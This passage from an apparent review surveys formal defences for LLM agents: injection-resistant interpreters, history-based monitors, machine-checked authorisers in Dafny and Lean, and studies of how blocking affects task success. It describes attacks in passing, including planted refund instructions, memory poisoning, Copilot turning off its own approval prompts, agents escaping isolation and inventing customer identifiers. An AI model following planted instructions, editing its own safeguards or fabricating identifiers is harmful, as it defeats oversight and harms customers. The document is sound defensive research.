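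All three agents kept their own guarantee, because each followed a program based on what it had received as trusted. But the coordinator had turned data into an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool, provided the agents can pass on what their tools return. The theorem shows only that some request would expose the system. In the benchmark, 0.5% of attacks on individually protected agents succeeded with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them in this way.

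The repair gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data. The current interpreter may still accept some instructions that tool output has influenced indirectly, because it inherits CaMeL's inability to detect such influence.

### Checking the program before it runs

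An operator can also inspect CaMeL's program before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search every path for rule violations. If the shop required approval before every refund, CaMeLoT could reject a program that had a path to `issue_refund` without an approval step. It would return that path to the privileged model, which could then repair the program. Because the rejected program never ran, the shop would have no tool calls to pay for or undo.

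Unlike Schneider's monitors, this check can cover liveness properties. If somebody must eventually close every incident ticket, the checker can find a path through the program that leaves a ticket open. But it checks the program's structure, so a closing step may still fail when it runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

### Rules over an action's history

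FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, lets an agent read untrusted content and choose its actions one by one, without requiring a program in advance. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, where an edge means that one event may have influenced another. Under their definition of influence, an action may depend on anything its agent observed beforehand. Just before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules about this history.

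In their main example, an agent has to summarise a supplier's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send the email. This rule stops it:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule blocks a message to an outsider if untrusted content and confidential data may both have influenced it. Further rules spread these two labels along the graph. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event, and the label for secrets spreads the same way. An email based only on a public document would go through. A check limited to the recipient and the text might not distinguish that email from a blocked one, especially if the agent had reworded the secret.

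History is less helpful with the planted refund. The kettle refund and the toaster refund both come after the agent reads the customer's message, so both are tainted, and a rule against tainted refunds would block both. The rule would need another fact, such as which order the employee named, so that it could allow a tainted refund only on that order. CaMeL tracks values separately, so it can distinguish an order number supplied by the employee from an amount supplied by the customer. But FORGE lets the agent change its plan when it learns something new. Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as a defence that tracks information flow, but completed substantially more tasks.

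### An agent that never obeys the message

A general theory of these defences needs a definition of a successful attack. Computer scientists often use noninterference, which here would mean that nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's private data. This is too strict for an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content as data and never obeys instructions in it.

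Suppose two runs of an agent have different secrets, σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub>. Let Act be the content that the attacker supplies and Obs what the attacker observes. The runs leak if

Act(run 1) = Act(run 2) and Obs(run 1) ≠ Obs(run 2),

since the attacker can then tell the secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the reference also has a pair of runs that leak the same two secrets. The attacker may need to send the reference something different. If an email tricks the assistant into revealing the user's calendar, the definition accepts it, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the calendar too. If the email also obtains a password reset code, the definition rejects it, because no email gets the code from the reference.

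That definition covers only leaks, so it can miss a fraudulent refund, which may reveal nothing. In a second paper from November, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), Dongol adds relative integrity. Roughly, the reference must be able to produce whatever effects an attacker can cause, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted content. Dongol's example is an agent that pays the invoice in Bob's latest email. An instruction to change the payee to Mallory passes, because an invoice that named Mallory would have had the same result. An instruction to also pay Mallory £1,000 fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.

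In the shop example, relative integrity rules out the toaster refund but allows the inflated price if the plan takes the amount from the customer. Any customer could then have asked for $150 outright, so the weakness is in the plan.

Dongol proved the results for both papers in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs for the first paper cover 25 small agents and take about 31,600 lines. Both sets of proofs concern formal models of agents, and they assume that a trusted interpreter runs the plan and that every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor. The plan must also exist before the agent reads anything untrusted. If the language model chooses each call as it goes, as in the shop's original support agent, there is no plan to compare the calls with.

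### Why the restriction must come first

The main positive result is a theorem about a fence, a restriction that takes tools away from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted data, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, then no injection can add a leak or an effect, whatever the plan. The theorem covers injections that each request a single tool call. It assumes that the model may obey an injection at any step, but on a schedule fixed in advance, so a secret can't influence when it obeys. It also assumes that the attacker can observe the content and order of messages but not their timing.

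A later fence fails because the model may obey as soon as it has read the attacker's text. Dongol compares three plans that each read an email and a secret, and call a lock that disables sending:

- Email, secret, lock: the model can send the secret before the lock takes effect.
- Email, lock, secret: the model can't send the new secret, but between the email and the lock it can send private data already in its memory.
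- Lock, then email: sending is already impossible when the attacker's text arrives.

An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor restores them while the old email is still in the model's input, the model may obey instructions in that email. Restoring them in a new session is safe if nothing from the old email carries over. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. Each new conversation loaded the memory, so starting a new one didn't remove the instruction.

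The table gives Dongol's verdicts on common defences. "Yes" means that injections add no leak, or no effect, beyond what the reference allows.

| Defence | Stops added leaks | Stops added effects |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Lock set after the read | No | No |
| Limit of one call, used before the read | Yes | Yes |
| Limit of one call, still unused at the read | No | No |
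| Only one permitted web address | Yes, for the two attacks modelled | No |
| Approval of the next call to a tool | No | No |
| Approval of the exact call | Yes, if timing is hidden | Yes |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model to ignore its instructions | No | No |
| Quarantined model without tags | No | Yes |
| Quarantined model with CaMeL-style tags | Yes | Yes |

If the shop's supervisor approves "the next refund", an injected refund can use up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the real one. If the supervisor approves $120 on order 8841, an injected call can at most make that same payment early. The verdict in the exact-approval row assumes that the model eventually stops obeying the attacker.

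The last row is also less favourable than it looks. In that test, the agent drafts a reply from the user's private notes and an email, and the monitor blocks every reply, including the honest one, because the notes influenced it. In another test, the plan sends a 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both values are harmless on their own and pass the tag check, but an injected answer can make the choice between them depend on the notes, so the attacker learns something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also tagging the conditions that determine a value, but Dongol hasn't analysed that mode yet.

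An early fence doesn't work for a support agent that has to pay refunds after reading messages. Dongol finds the same problem in a banking task from AgentDojo, where a bill contains an instruction to make an extra payment to the attacker. A fence blocks both the extra payment and payment of the bill. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to the attacker's account, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

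The agent must also be unable to change its own restrictions. In a flaw reported in 2025, instructions in a source file could get GitHub Copilot to edit a settings file without asking the user. The edit turned off approval prompts, so Copilot could then run a command that would otherwise have needed approval. In Dongol's model, protecting the settings file and requiring approval for every command fixes the flaw. Later versions of the editor ask the user before the agent edits that file.

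### A password check that the model decides

An agent can pass each of Dongol's two tests separately and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop's agent may reveal order details only to a customer whose email contains the right credential, and a quarantined model checks for it. An attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model wrongly reports that the credential is there. Under the first test, this adds no leak, because the reference already reveals whether an email contains the credential. Under the second, it adds no effect, because an email with the correct credential would have received the same reply. But the injected sentence lets the attacker get any customer's order details without knowing or guessing that customer's credential, which the reference would require.

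Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires the same pair of reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The support agent fails this test. Recorded games of Tensor Trust, in which players protect accounts with prompts, show that models make this mistake. The text "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts that had 36 different access codes among them. Dongol selected those accounts because the text worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

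To repair this, the model should only extract the credential from the email, and ordinary code should compare it with the stored one. The model can still extract the wrong text, but whatever it extracts, a single email cannot give access to the orders of two customers with different credentials.

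## Machine-checked proofs of agent frameworks and authorisers

Dongol's proofs concern formal models of agents, so a developer still has to write a program that matches the model. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a property of an agent framework and generate the running program from the verified code. They use Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes a specification beside the code and an automatic prover checks that the code meets it. The framework is PocketFlow, which its developer advertises as having only 100 lines.

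### A model that may return anything

Nobody can specify in advance what a language model will write, so Moon and Varshney represent the model in their Dafny code as a method with no body. Its declaration specifies only the return type, `Action`, so Dafny has to check the rest of the program for every possible value of that type. Verification researchers call this technique "havoc".

A prover can follow the branches of the surrounding program and show that each one is safe for all the values that lead to it. This covers every combination of tool name and argument, which testing could never do. Such a proof is manageable for PocketFlow, which has a short main loop and four kinds of action.

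An unverified parser converts the model's text into an `Action` before the proof applies. If it misparses a request, the framework receives the wrong action, but the proof covers that action too. The danger is that the parser does something other than return an action, such as run code when given crafted text.

More formally, the framework starts each step in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, emits an event *e* and moves to a state *s*′. The event represents an outside effect, or no effect if the framework refuses the action. A policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), and the theorem states that for every sequence of actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …

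Π(*s*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>, *e*<sub>i</sub>, *s*<sub>i+1</sub>) holds at every step *i*.

To prove this, Moon and Varshney first show that a simplified framework is safe for every sequence of actions. They then show that the detailed framework starts in a matching state, that each of its steps matches a step of the simplified one, and that the detailed step is safe whenever the simplified step is. Every run of the detailed framework therefore matches a safe run of the simplified one, so it is also safe.

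### One policy and its proof

The PocketFlow policy has three rules. An agent may read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the online shop lists `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`. The framework records the tool calls it makes, and Dafny has to prove the following for every moment `i` in a run and every entry `j` in the record:

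`trace[i].tool_calls[j] in c.allowed_tools`

The proof is by induction. The record is empty when the run starts, so the rule holds. Suppose the rule holds at some later point and the model returns an arbitrary action. If the action calls `issue_refund`, the framework finds the tool on the list, makes the call and records it, so the rule still holds. If the action calls `delete_customer`, the framework blocks the call and the record doesn't change. If a developer had left out the check, `delete_customer` could end up in the record, and Dafny would reject the program before anyone ran it.

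Like Hossain and colleagues' tool gate, this rule checks only the tool's name, so the verified framework would allow a refund of any size without a supervisor's approval. The method can handle stronger rules because Π may refer to an action's arguments and the state. For example, the shop could keep a list of unused approvals in the state, like the one in Schneider's security automaton. But somebody has to write a rule that checks this list, and the PocketFlow proof doesn't include one.

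The file rule requires every recorded path to start with the workspace's path, but `/workspace/../payroll` starts with `/workspace` and leads outside the workspace. The rule confines the agent only if other code resolves such paths first.

### The effort, and a proof about an empty list

Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 read a workflow's source code, write the specification and proof, and repair the proof when Dafny rejects it. They ran it four times on two workflows. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny then checked each path through a workflow in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney don't report the length of the proof or the hours of human work that went into the pipeline.

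The proof applies to the Python that Dafny generates from the verified code, not to the original Python that developers get when they install PocketFlow in the usual way. The model of the framework also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Omitting concurrency is a serious gap for agent frameworks, since the refunds that Khan saw go out during an approval pause came from parallel branches.

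A prover can also confirm a specification that guarantees nothing useful. To guard against this, the pipeline breaks the proof in two ways and requires Dafny to reject both versions. It also hides the framework's code from the language model while the model writes the safety property, so that the property can't merely describe what the code already does.

One comparison run got past these defences. The agent in the workflow was allowed to read only approved documents, but the template for safety properties had records for files and tool calls, not for documents. Moon and Varshney let the language model see the code in this run, and it left the record of tool calls empty. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, which was true because there were none. The proof passed every check without limiting which documents the agent could read. With the code hidden, the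 language model had recorded document reads as tool calls and proved the intended rule.

### One call through Agenra

A developer can also verify just the component that authorises calls, instead of the framework. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) does this with Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A small, well-tested kernel checks every Lean proof, whereas Dafny relies on a complex automatic solver (*Goedel-Code-Prover*, 2026). Agenra's compiled Lean core decides which calls to allow at run time, and the Python code around it runs the tools.

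In the paper's main example, an agent has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once. The agent reads the report, runs it through the `Sanitize` tool, which selects the approved fields, and looks up Alice's address in a directory. For each result, it receives a handle to a stored value that it can't alter. It then proposes `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`.

Python translates the handles into Lean's identifiers and forwards the call. Lean looks up the values in its record of the task and checks that:

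- the body is classified as public and came from `Sanitize`;
- the recipient is the address that the designated directory lookup returned;
- both the user's and the application's permission lists have a send left in their quotas;
- an unused approval exists for exactly these values, if the application requires one.

If the agent runs `Sanitize` again and gets identical text, the old approval doesn't apply, because the new text has a different identity. If every check passes, Lean deducts one send from both quotas and marks the approval as used. Python calls the mail tool only after that. If the mail server fails, the quotas and the approval aren't restored, so Alice may receive nothing, but the agent can't send the report twice.

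Agenra also checks whether a policy change breaks existing workflows, which can happen even when the change only widens a permission. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, with the permission for B listed first. An administrator then widens that permission to cover either file. Agenra counts each deletion against the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the widened one. The agent can then delete A again but can't delete B. Of 51 test revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The certificate doesn't establish that a revision is safe, since raising the quota in Alice's example to two keeps every old workflow but also allows a second approved send.

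### What Lean proved about the running code

Some of the proofs are about functions that run in the live system, and others are about companion models. All of them depend on conditions that Lean can't check:

| Claim | What Lean checked | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed a quota or reuse an approval | The live functions that charge quotas and consume approvals | Calls arrive one at a time, and Python runs exactly the call that Lean approved |
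| The message body came from `Sanitize` | The live check of a value's origin | Python reports every input, and `Sanitize` removes what it should |
| Private data leaves only through a trusted release | A property of the live system's state, for certain kinds of rule | The labels are correct, and no tool reads data it hasn't declared |
| A new policy keeps old workflows intact | The certificate, using the live matching rules | Outside services return the same results under both policies |
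| No forbidden sequence exists up to a given length | A search that uses the live functions | The list of possible tool results and reviewer decisions is complete |

The last column lists much of what could go wrong in practice. Lean confirms that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer read the message. If a framework logs Lean's refusal as an error and runs the tool anyway, Lean's check gives no protection. Agenra doesn't isolate its Python layer from other Python code in the same process, so an agent that can run code there could tamper with that layer. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, similarly uses Lean for its core theorems but not for its probability bounds or its protocol for sharing memory between users.

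The first policy for Alice's report required the message body to be public but did not require it to come from `Sanitize`, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls recorded in agent trials, the policy allowed five such messages, while their handwritten guard allowed none. They added the missing rule, but an attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through `Sanitize` first, so they needed another rule about the tool's input. The Lean proofs were valid throughout but could not reveal the gap, because they concern whatever policy the application installs.

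In the live trials, the verified guard also showed no security advantage over the handwritten one. With one model, Qwen, 15 of 20 fixed attacks got an unguarded agent to send the raw report, and none did with either guard in place. Verification adds assurance about calls that nobody tried, but a trial of this size can't measure that benefit.

### When a tool does more than it declares

Agenra takes each tool's description of its effects on trust. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, make this assumption explicit by giving every call an effect contract, a signed list that must include everything the call could do. Let Effects(*c*) be the real effects of a call *c*, κ(*c*) the effects in its contract, and *C* the effects that the user has granted. The gate allows *c* only if κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*. If the contract is complete, then

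Effects(*c*) ⊆ κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*,

so the call can't do anything the user hasn't granted.

In the shop's case, the contract for a refund might list one effect, a payment of $120 to the customer. Suppose the payment provider then starts emailing customers after every refund. The gate correctly allows the call because the payment is in the grant, but the contract is incomplete, so the provider also sends an email that nobody authorised.

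Wei and Xiong collect the assumptions behind their theorems into five invariants:

- Permissions and effect contracts arrive with valid signatures, and ordinary data never carries authority.
- Every contract covers all the real effects of its call.
- Every effect passes a gate that checks it against the user's grant and refuses calls with no known contract.
- A shared ledger reserves money and other limited resources atomically, recognises repeated requests, and refuses new ones when it is unavailable.
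- Labels and restrictions keep their meaning when a request moves from one protocol to another.

For each invariant, Wei and Xiong list the theorems that fail without it, which helps anyone auditing a system. The proofs are short arguments on paper, and nobody has yet measured a deployment of the design.

The second invariant is probably the hardest to satisfy for an outside service. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that people have to assemble such a contract from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour. In their design, the service's operator or an authorised auditor signs each contract for one version of the service. When the provider releases a version that sends emails, the gate refuses calls to it until someone signs a new contract. This catches announced updates, but the signature only shows who made the declaration and doesn't prove that it is true. Signed contracts are also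 far from ordinary practice. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. About 41% of them required no authentication.

For commands that run on the operator's own computer, software can observe the effects instead of relying on a declaration of them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It translates the resulting system calls into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload", which a policy engine written in Lean then checks. For example, Tether lets an agent upload a harmless report, but blocks the same upload command if the agent has copied the company's confidential inventory into the report.

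Lean checks general properties of the policy language, for instance that no other rule can override a mandatory one. It doesn't check the translation from system calls, so Sistla and colleagues tested that with randomly generated scripts. On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could model and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. That result excludes attacks that look like legitimate work and attacks through databases or background services, though Tether can detect and block all access to those databases and services. Tether also can't observe what a remote service does after receiving a request, so the shop would still need a contract for the payment provider.

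### Does alignment stop mattering?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the model wants or how capable it is. The theorem supports this, since it has no assumption about the model's behaviour. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a similar result in Lean for agents that test websites for security flaws. A monitor receives a sequence *P* of proposed effects and keeps only those that a contract *C* permits. For every finite *P*,

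Run<sub>C</sub>(*P*) satisfies *C*,

where Run<sub>C</sub>(*P*) is the sequence of effects that the monitor lets through. If a malicious page persuades the agent to send its findings to `evil.com`, the monitor blocks the request because that address is outside the contract.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the model as an adversary that may do anything, and calls this the strongest position available without knowledge of the model's internals. Relying instead on assumptions about how likely each output is would guarantee only average behaviour.

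But the theorem covers only what the policy forbids. A website tester could hide its findings inside a permitted request, a case David and colleagues exclude from their model. The shop's agent could refund the wrong customer within its limits. A well-aligned AI model would be less likely to do either, so alignment still matters for everything the policy allows.

In practice, the assumptions can also depend on the model. A more capable model is more likely to find a flaw in the running code or a route around it, even though, as Moon and Varshney argue, the match between the code and its specification doesn't weaken as models improve. OpenAI's agents, for example, defeated isolation that was in place. After such an escape, the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes everything the agent can do.

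Parsers, compilers and operating systems remain in the trusted computing base, and lean-zip, a compression library whose core has Lean proofs, shows how they can fail. According to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs outside the proofs. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* reports that one was in an unproved module, which used a size from an archive file's header without checking it, and the other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime. Agenra's core also depends on Lean's runtime.

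A language model can also affect the guarantee before the agent runs. Claude models wrote the PocketFlow specifications, including the one that proved a fact about an empty list. Dafny can reject a false proof, whether the error is accidental or deliberate, but a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it forbids the right things.

### From PocketFlow to larger frameworks

Moon and Varshney name LangChain as a natural next target and acknowledge that a wider interface needs more proof cases. A general tool for running shell commands may be a worse problem than the number of actions, because a rule about tool names can only allow or forbid the shell as a whole. A large framework also has parallel branches, saved runs and third-party tools, and the PocketFlow proof models none of the concurrency involved.

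The labour of writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports a workflow in which Claude Code built proofs for more than thirty algorithms, including a difficult graph algorithm by Hopcroft and Tarjan. A graph algorithm has a precise specification and no effects on outside systems, but for an agent framework, people still have to decide what each action should be allowed to do and find every route by which the agent can affect those systems.

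Exhaustive search becomes slow even for small tasks. Agenra's search of the six-tool report example visited 66,575 states in less than a second for sequences of up to six events. For eight events, it visited 12.3 million states in over two and a half minutes.

A separate authoriser is easier to reuse with another framework, because Agenra's proofs about quotas and approvals don't depend on the size of the framework that calls it. Each new framework still has to deliver calls one at a time, respect refusals and leave no other route to the tools. Verifying a small gate that holds the payment key is therefore more realistic for a shop that runs LangGraph than verifying LangGraph itself.

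## What blocking bad actions does to the agent's work

When a gate blocks a refund, the agent has to find another way to finish the task or give up. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used 2,970 simulated conversations to measure how often agents finish a task within the rules when something checks their actions.

### A checker that stopped 94% of bad proposals

The tasks came from τ-bench, the simulated shop and airline conversations that Khan also used. Both sets come with written rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. Sah and colleagues compared three designs:

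- Tool-Calling: a language model proposes actions, and the software carries them out at once.
- Triad: the same model plays three parts. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it on general grounds.
- Triad-Safety: the arrangement is the same, but the verifier's instructions also include the written rules.

When the verifier rejects a proposal, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in a row, the software carries out the last proposal anyway. The verifier gives no structural guarantee, both because of this override and because a language model makes its decisions.

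To score the results, let *R*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if task *i* ends with the correct records and 0 otherwise, and let *V*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the agent broke a rule on the way. For *n* tasks,

safe success = (1/*n*) Σ *R*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *V*<sub>i</sub>)
unsafe success = (1/*n*) Σ *R*<sub>i</sub>*V*<sub>i</sub>

and the remaining tasks are failures. An agent that changes the right order without checking who is asking scores an unsafe success. The table compares Tool-Calling with Triad-Safety for the two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Both are small and far weaker than today's best.

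| Model and tasks | Safe success, without and with the verifier | Unsafe success, without and with | Failure, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0%, 0.0% | 22.7%, 23.3% | 77.3%, 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0%, 0.6% | 21.2%, 20.9% | 78.8%, 78.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7%, 4.7% | 28.0%, 20.7% | 71.3%, 74.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6%, 2.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% | 95.1%, 94.5% |

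On retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the verifier stopped 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke a rule. (The paper also calls this 94% of episodes, but its definition counts proposals.) Yet unsafe success hardly changed. One missed violation is enough to make a conversation unsafe, and the verifier's instructions exempted a common kind of violation. An audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of this model's retail conversations. In one conversation run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The verifier's prompt requires it to approve customer-search tools, so it would probably have approved that lookup.

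### What happened after a rejection

Sah and colleagues report that agents seldom recovered from a block, with a recovery rate of 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks and near zero on retail tasks. But they count any later success as recovery, even an unsafe one, and the same setup completed only 23.3% of airline tasks overall. For GPT-OSS-20B, the retail rate of zero is based on just three safety rejections.

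Another breakdown covers all 1,980 conversations that used a verifier. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the verifier rejected something, 13.1% when a tool returned an error, and 7.7% when both happened. A rejection alone was associated with a fairly small drop in completion, although the blocked tasks may also have been harder.

More turns helped agents finish tasks but didn't make them follow the rules. In a separate retail experiment, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased GPT-OSS-20B's success from 3.2% to 5.2%. Raising it to 80 added nothing further, and safe success stayed near zero throughout. GLM-4-9B, which was slower, had completed 17.3% of airline tasks by turn 15 and 28.7% by turn 30 without a verifier. These tests varied the number of turns allowed, so they don't show how recovery changes when the task is longer.

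The "tax" in the title is mostly extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, whereas SoundGate, which uses no language model, added about a millisecond to each write. Failing closed would have prevented almost no successes in this experiment, because agents reached three straight rejections in only 28 conversations, and only one of those ended in success.

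### Fixed rules on the same benchmark

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got much better results on τ-bench with Agent-C, which checks each tool call against formal rules while the model is writing it. One rule lets an agent read an order only if it has already looked up a customer and that customer owns the order. Another allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, tests the proposed call against the history and the current records. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

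Under the ownership rule, looking up an invented "John Doe" would give the agent access only to John Doe's orders.

Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so their measure resembles safe success. With Agent-C, the completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised it from 25.5% to 53.3%, while DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, reduced it to 9.6%. CaMeL lost seven points on AgentDojo. Blocking can therefore help or hurt the agent's work, depending on the quality of the check and what the agent can do next.

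Agent-C's conformance was 100% by design, because Kamath and colleagues measured conformance against the same rules that Agent-C enforces. They prove that every call it releases obeys those rules, but they don't prove that the agent will find such a call. If the agent finds none within a limited number of attempts, Agent-C reports an error and performs no action. With Agent-C, GPT-5 still failed to complete about 29% of tasks.

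*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and gave the evidence for the verifier tax the lowest of four ratings, because it comes from a single unreplicated study. The review cites two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety rule, though that benchmark did not test a system that blocks actions.

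Dantas and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that blocked agents search for other unsafe routes. The results from Sah and colleagues give this little support. In three of the four settings, unsafe success was about as common with a verifier as without one, and in the fourth it was less common with a verifier. Dantas and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that a refusal puts the agent in a situation its training rarely covered. If the agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, the expected number of errors over *T* steps could then grow like *T*<sup>2</sup>ε instead of *T*ε.

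More usefully, they suggest that enforcement should cover whole plans, check identifiers against real records and offer a safe alternative after a refusal. Agent-C offers such alternatives for one action at a time. Sah and colleagues propose a version of the identifier check in which ordinary code rejects any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result. The check would also have to accept an email address that the customer typed, or customers couldn't prove who they were.

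### A listed action and a finished task

A gate can ensure that a listed action never occurs. Whether the task ends safely, or ends at all, also depends on what the agent has already done and what it does next. If the online shop's agent cancels an order so that it can place a corrected one, and the gate then refuses the new order, the customer has no order even though the gate worked correctly.

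Sometimes the agent should refuse a request. In one airline conversation, a customer demanded a full refund and said they had booked ten hours earlier, but the airline's records showed that the 24-hour limit had passed. The verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted this as a success.

Harm can also come from steps that are all on the permitted list. The shop's agent may read customer records, because it answers questions about orders, and email outside addresses, because it arranges couriers. It needs only these two permissions to read the whole customer list and email it to a stranger. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules must therefore judge the path, meaning the agent's steps so far together with the next one. They write each rule as a function

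π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent, *P* its past steps, *s* the proposed action and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that *s* breaks the rule. Several of their rules could catch the stolen customer list:

- An approval rule blocks outside messages from a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears in *P*.
- A sensitivity rule scores an outside message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If customer lists rate 3 on a scale of 4, the score is 0.75.
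- An information barrier stops an agent that has read one protected set of data from working with another. It uses Σ, because the agent may have obtained the data through a colleague's agent.

The gate can keep a short summary, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether an approval has occurred, instead of rereading the full history each time.

The approval rule is too loose. If a supervisor approves a courier email in the morning, that approval stays in *P* and would also satisfy the rule for sending the customer list in the afternoon. Each approval should cover one exact message, as a KedgeFlow grant covers one exact action. The sensitivity rule is too strict. After the agent reads a customer's address, the rule also gives a high score to the courier booking that needs the address.

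Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores as 1 − Π(1 − π<sub>j</sub>). If two rules each score an action at 0.3, the combined score is 0.51, so together they could block an action that neither would block alone. The combined score is the probability of at least one violation only if each score is a true probability and the violations are independent. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that current scores only indicate severity. They also leave open how to stop an agent that learns its scores and reaches a forbidden result through a series of low-scoring steps.

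### The argument for several layers

A record of the past doesn't contain facts that emerge later. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May, conclude that no single layer can certify an agent's safety. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. They divide the checks by when the necessary information becomes available:

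- Before the robot acts, a user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, such as not disturbing residents who are resting.
- Once sensors report on the building, an operational layer checks whether the robot may work in these conditions. It cancels the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

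Suppose a robot has the same plan in two runs, but Room 15 is open in one and closed in the other. A checker with access only to the plan must give the same answer in both, so it either permits a forbidden visit or blocks a harmless one. Two runs with the same plan and the same building conditions can also end differently if a resident steps into the robot's path in one of them. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages must leave something unchecked or hide the three stages inside one component.

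Each layer then carries a probabilistic contract. If its assumptions hold, it delivers its guarantee with some probability, and that guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub>, the probability that all three hold is at least

*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> − 2

even if failures in one layer make failures in another more likely. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this gives 0.77. If the second value falls to 0.75, the lower bound drops to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

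The point about timing is sound, and it supports the fresh check when a supervisor answers. But the claim about layers depends partly on how layers are defined, since a single component that checks at three times counts as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues place Agent-C entirely in the user layer, although it reads the order's current owner and payment method just before a call. For a shop, one gate at the tool call could cover much of what they assign to the first two layers.

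A fixed rule can decide once later information arrives, so needing that information doesn't make an assurance probabilistic. The paper's own operational layer gives a fixed yes-or-no verdict. The assurance becomes probabilistic because sensors, language models and estimates of the building's state can be wrong. Bensalem and colleagues accept that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable where achievable, but argue that a whole agent system can't have one.

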